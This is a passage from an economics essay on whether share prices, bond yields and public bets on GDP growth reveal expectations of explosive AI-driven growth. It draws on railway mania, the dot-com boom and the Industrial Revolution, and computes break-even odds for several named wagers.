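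Chow and colleagues give other reasons why investors who expected transformative AI might not bid up shares. Shares are worthless after extinction. Governments might seize the most successful AI companies, or the companies might give away some of their profits. The most successful company might also be private, with shares the public can't buy.

High share prices for AI companies imply that investors expect large profits, but these companies could earn very large profits while the economy grows at an ordinary rate. An extra $1 trillion a year in profit would equal about 3 percent of American GDP, an amount the economy usually adds in a year or two. Some of that profit would also come from sales taken from other firms or from wages that employers no longer pay, so it would not be new output.

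Comparing different kinds of shares could tell us more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected transformative AI, companies that supply or complement it would gain value and companies it could replace would lose value. But share prices could also move this way if AI took over a few industries and barely affected total growth.

### Railways, the internet and the Industrial Revolution

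During Britain's railway mania, railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. The yield on British government bonds stayed below 4 percent throughout. Britain built the railways, but its economy did not grow explosively, so bond yields were a better guide to the economy than railway share prices.

The internet boom affected bonds more. The thirty-year real yield peaked at 4.4 percent in January 2000. With d at 1 percent and k at 1, this implies that income per person would grow 3.4 percent a year, but it has grown well below 2 percent a year since then. An economist who read the yield as a forecast would have been too optimistic by a couple of percentage points, but would not have expected explosive growth. Shares did far worse, with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index losing more than three quarters of its value by October 2002.

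Explosive growth didn't follow either boom, so we can't learn from them whether bond yields would rise before it. The closest thing to a test is the Industrial Revolution, the largest change in growth on record. British government bonds yielded around 3 percent in the 1750s and again around 1850, although growth had picked up in between. Wars had pushed yields up for long periods, so any effect of growth is hard to see. British growth also sped up by only about a percentage point, so the formula would predict only a small rise in yields. An investor who relied on bond yields to detect the change would probably have missed it.

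### Wagers on explosive growth

Some people have bet directly on explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out an agreement from August between Moll, who doubts that double-digit growth is near, and four others. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 that American GDP per person will not rise by 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it will, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. If p is the probability of such growth, the two sides break even when

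p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

which gives p = 60/300, or 20 percent. The bet is attractive to people who think the chance is higher than that and want the growth side, and to people who think it is lower and want the other. It doesn't show how much higher or lower their own estimates are.

The 20 percent also assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. The agreement adjusts the stakes for inflation, but an extra dollar still matters less to someone who has become much richer. If fast growth would make a bettor W times as rich as they would otherwise be, and k is 1, the break-even probability becomes

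p = W / (W + 4)

The growth side of the bet breaks even at a 22 percent chance of explosive growth if that growth would make the bettor 15 percent richer, 33 percent if twice as rich and 71 percent if ten times as rich. Someone who thought explosive growth had a 30 percent chance could therefore sensibly refuse that side if they expected it to make them twice as rich.

The risk of disaster also discourages people from betting on explosive growth. If half of all growth explosions ended in a catastrophe after which nobody could collect, the break-even probability would rise to 33 percent, even for someone who expected to get no richer. Neither side has set money aside, so the winners also depend on the losers' willingness to pay. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Such a charity might value the money more than a newly rich person would, but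 by then it might be too late to prevent some of those risks.

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI workers to multiply much faster than people can, made two longer bets in 2023, again at odds of 4 to 1. He wins both if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000. Barnett also wins that bet if world energy use rises by the same proportion. The economist Bryan Caplan, who describes both bets in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500 on output alone.

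Caplan expected to lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI, but still doubted that better AI would lead to explosive growth. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones such as building permits that take a decade to obtain. He also asked how world output could more than double in a year, although Barnett needs only a 30 percent rise to win.

Both pairs measured their stakes in units of an American share index, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. This protects the value of the winnings only if share prices keep up with the economy, which they might not if k is above 1.
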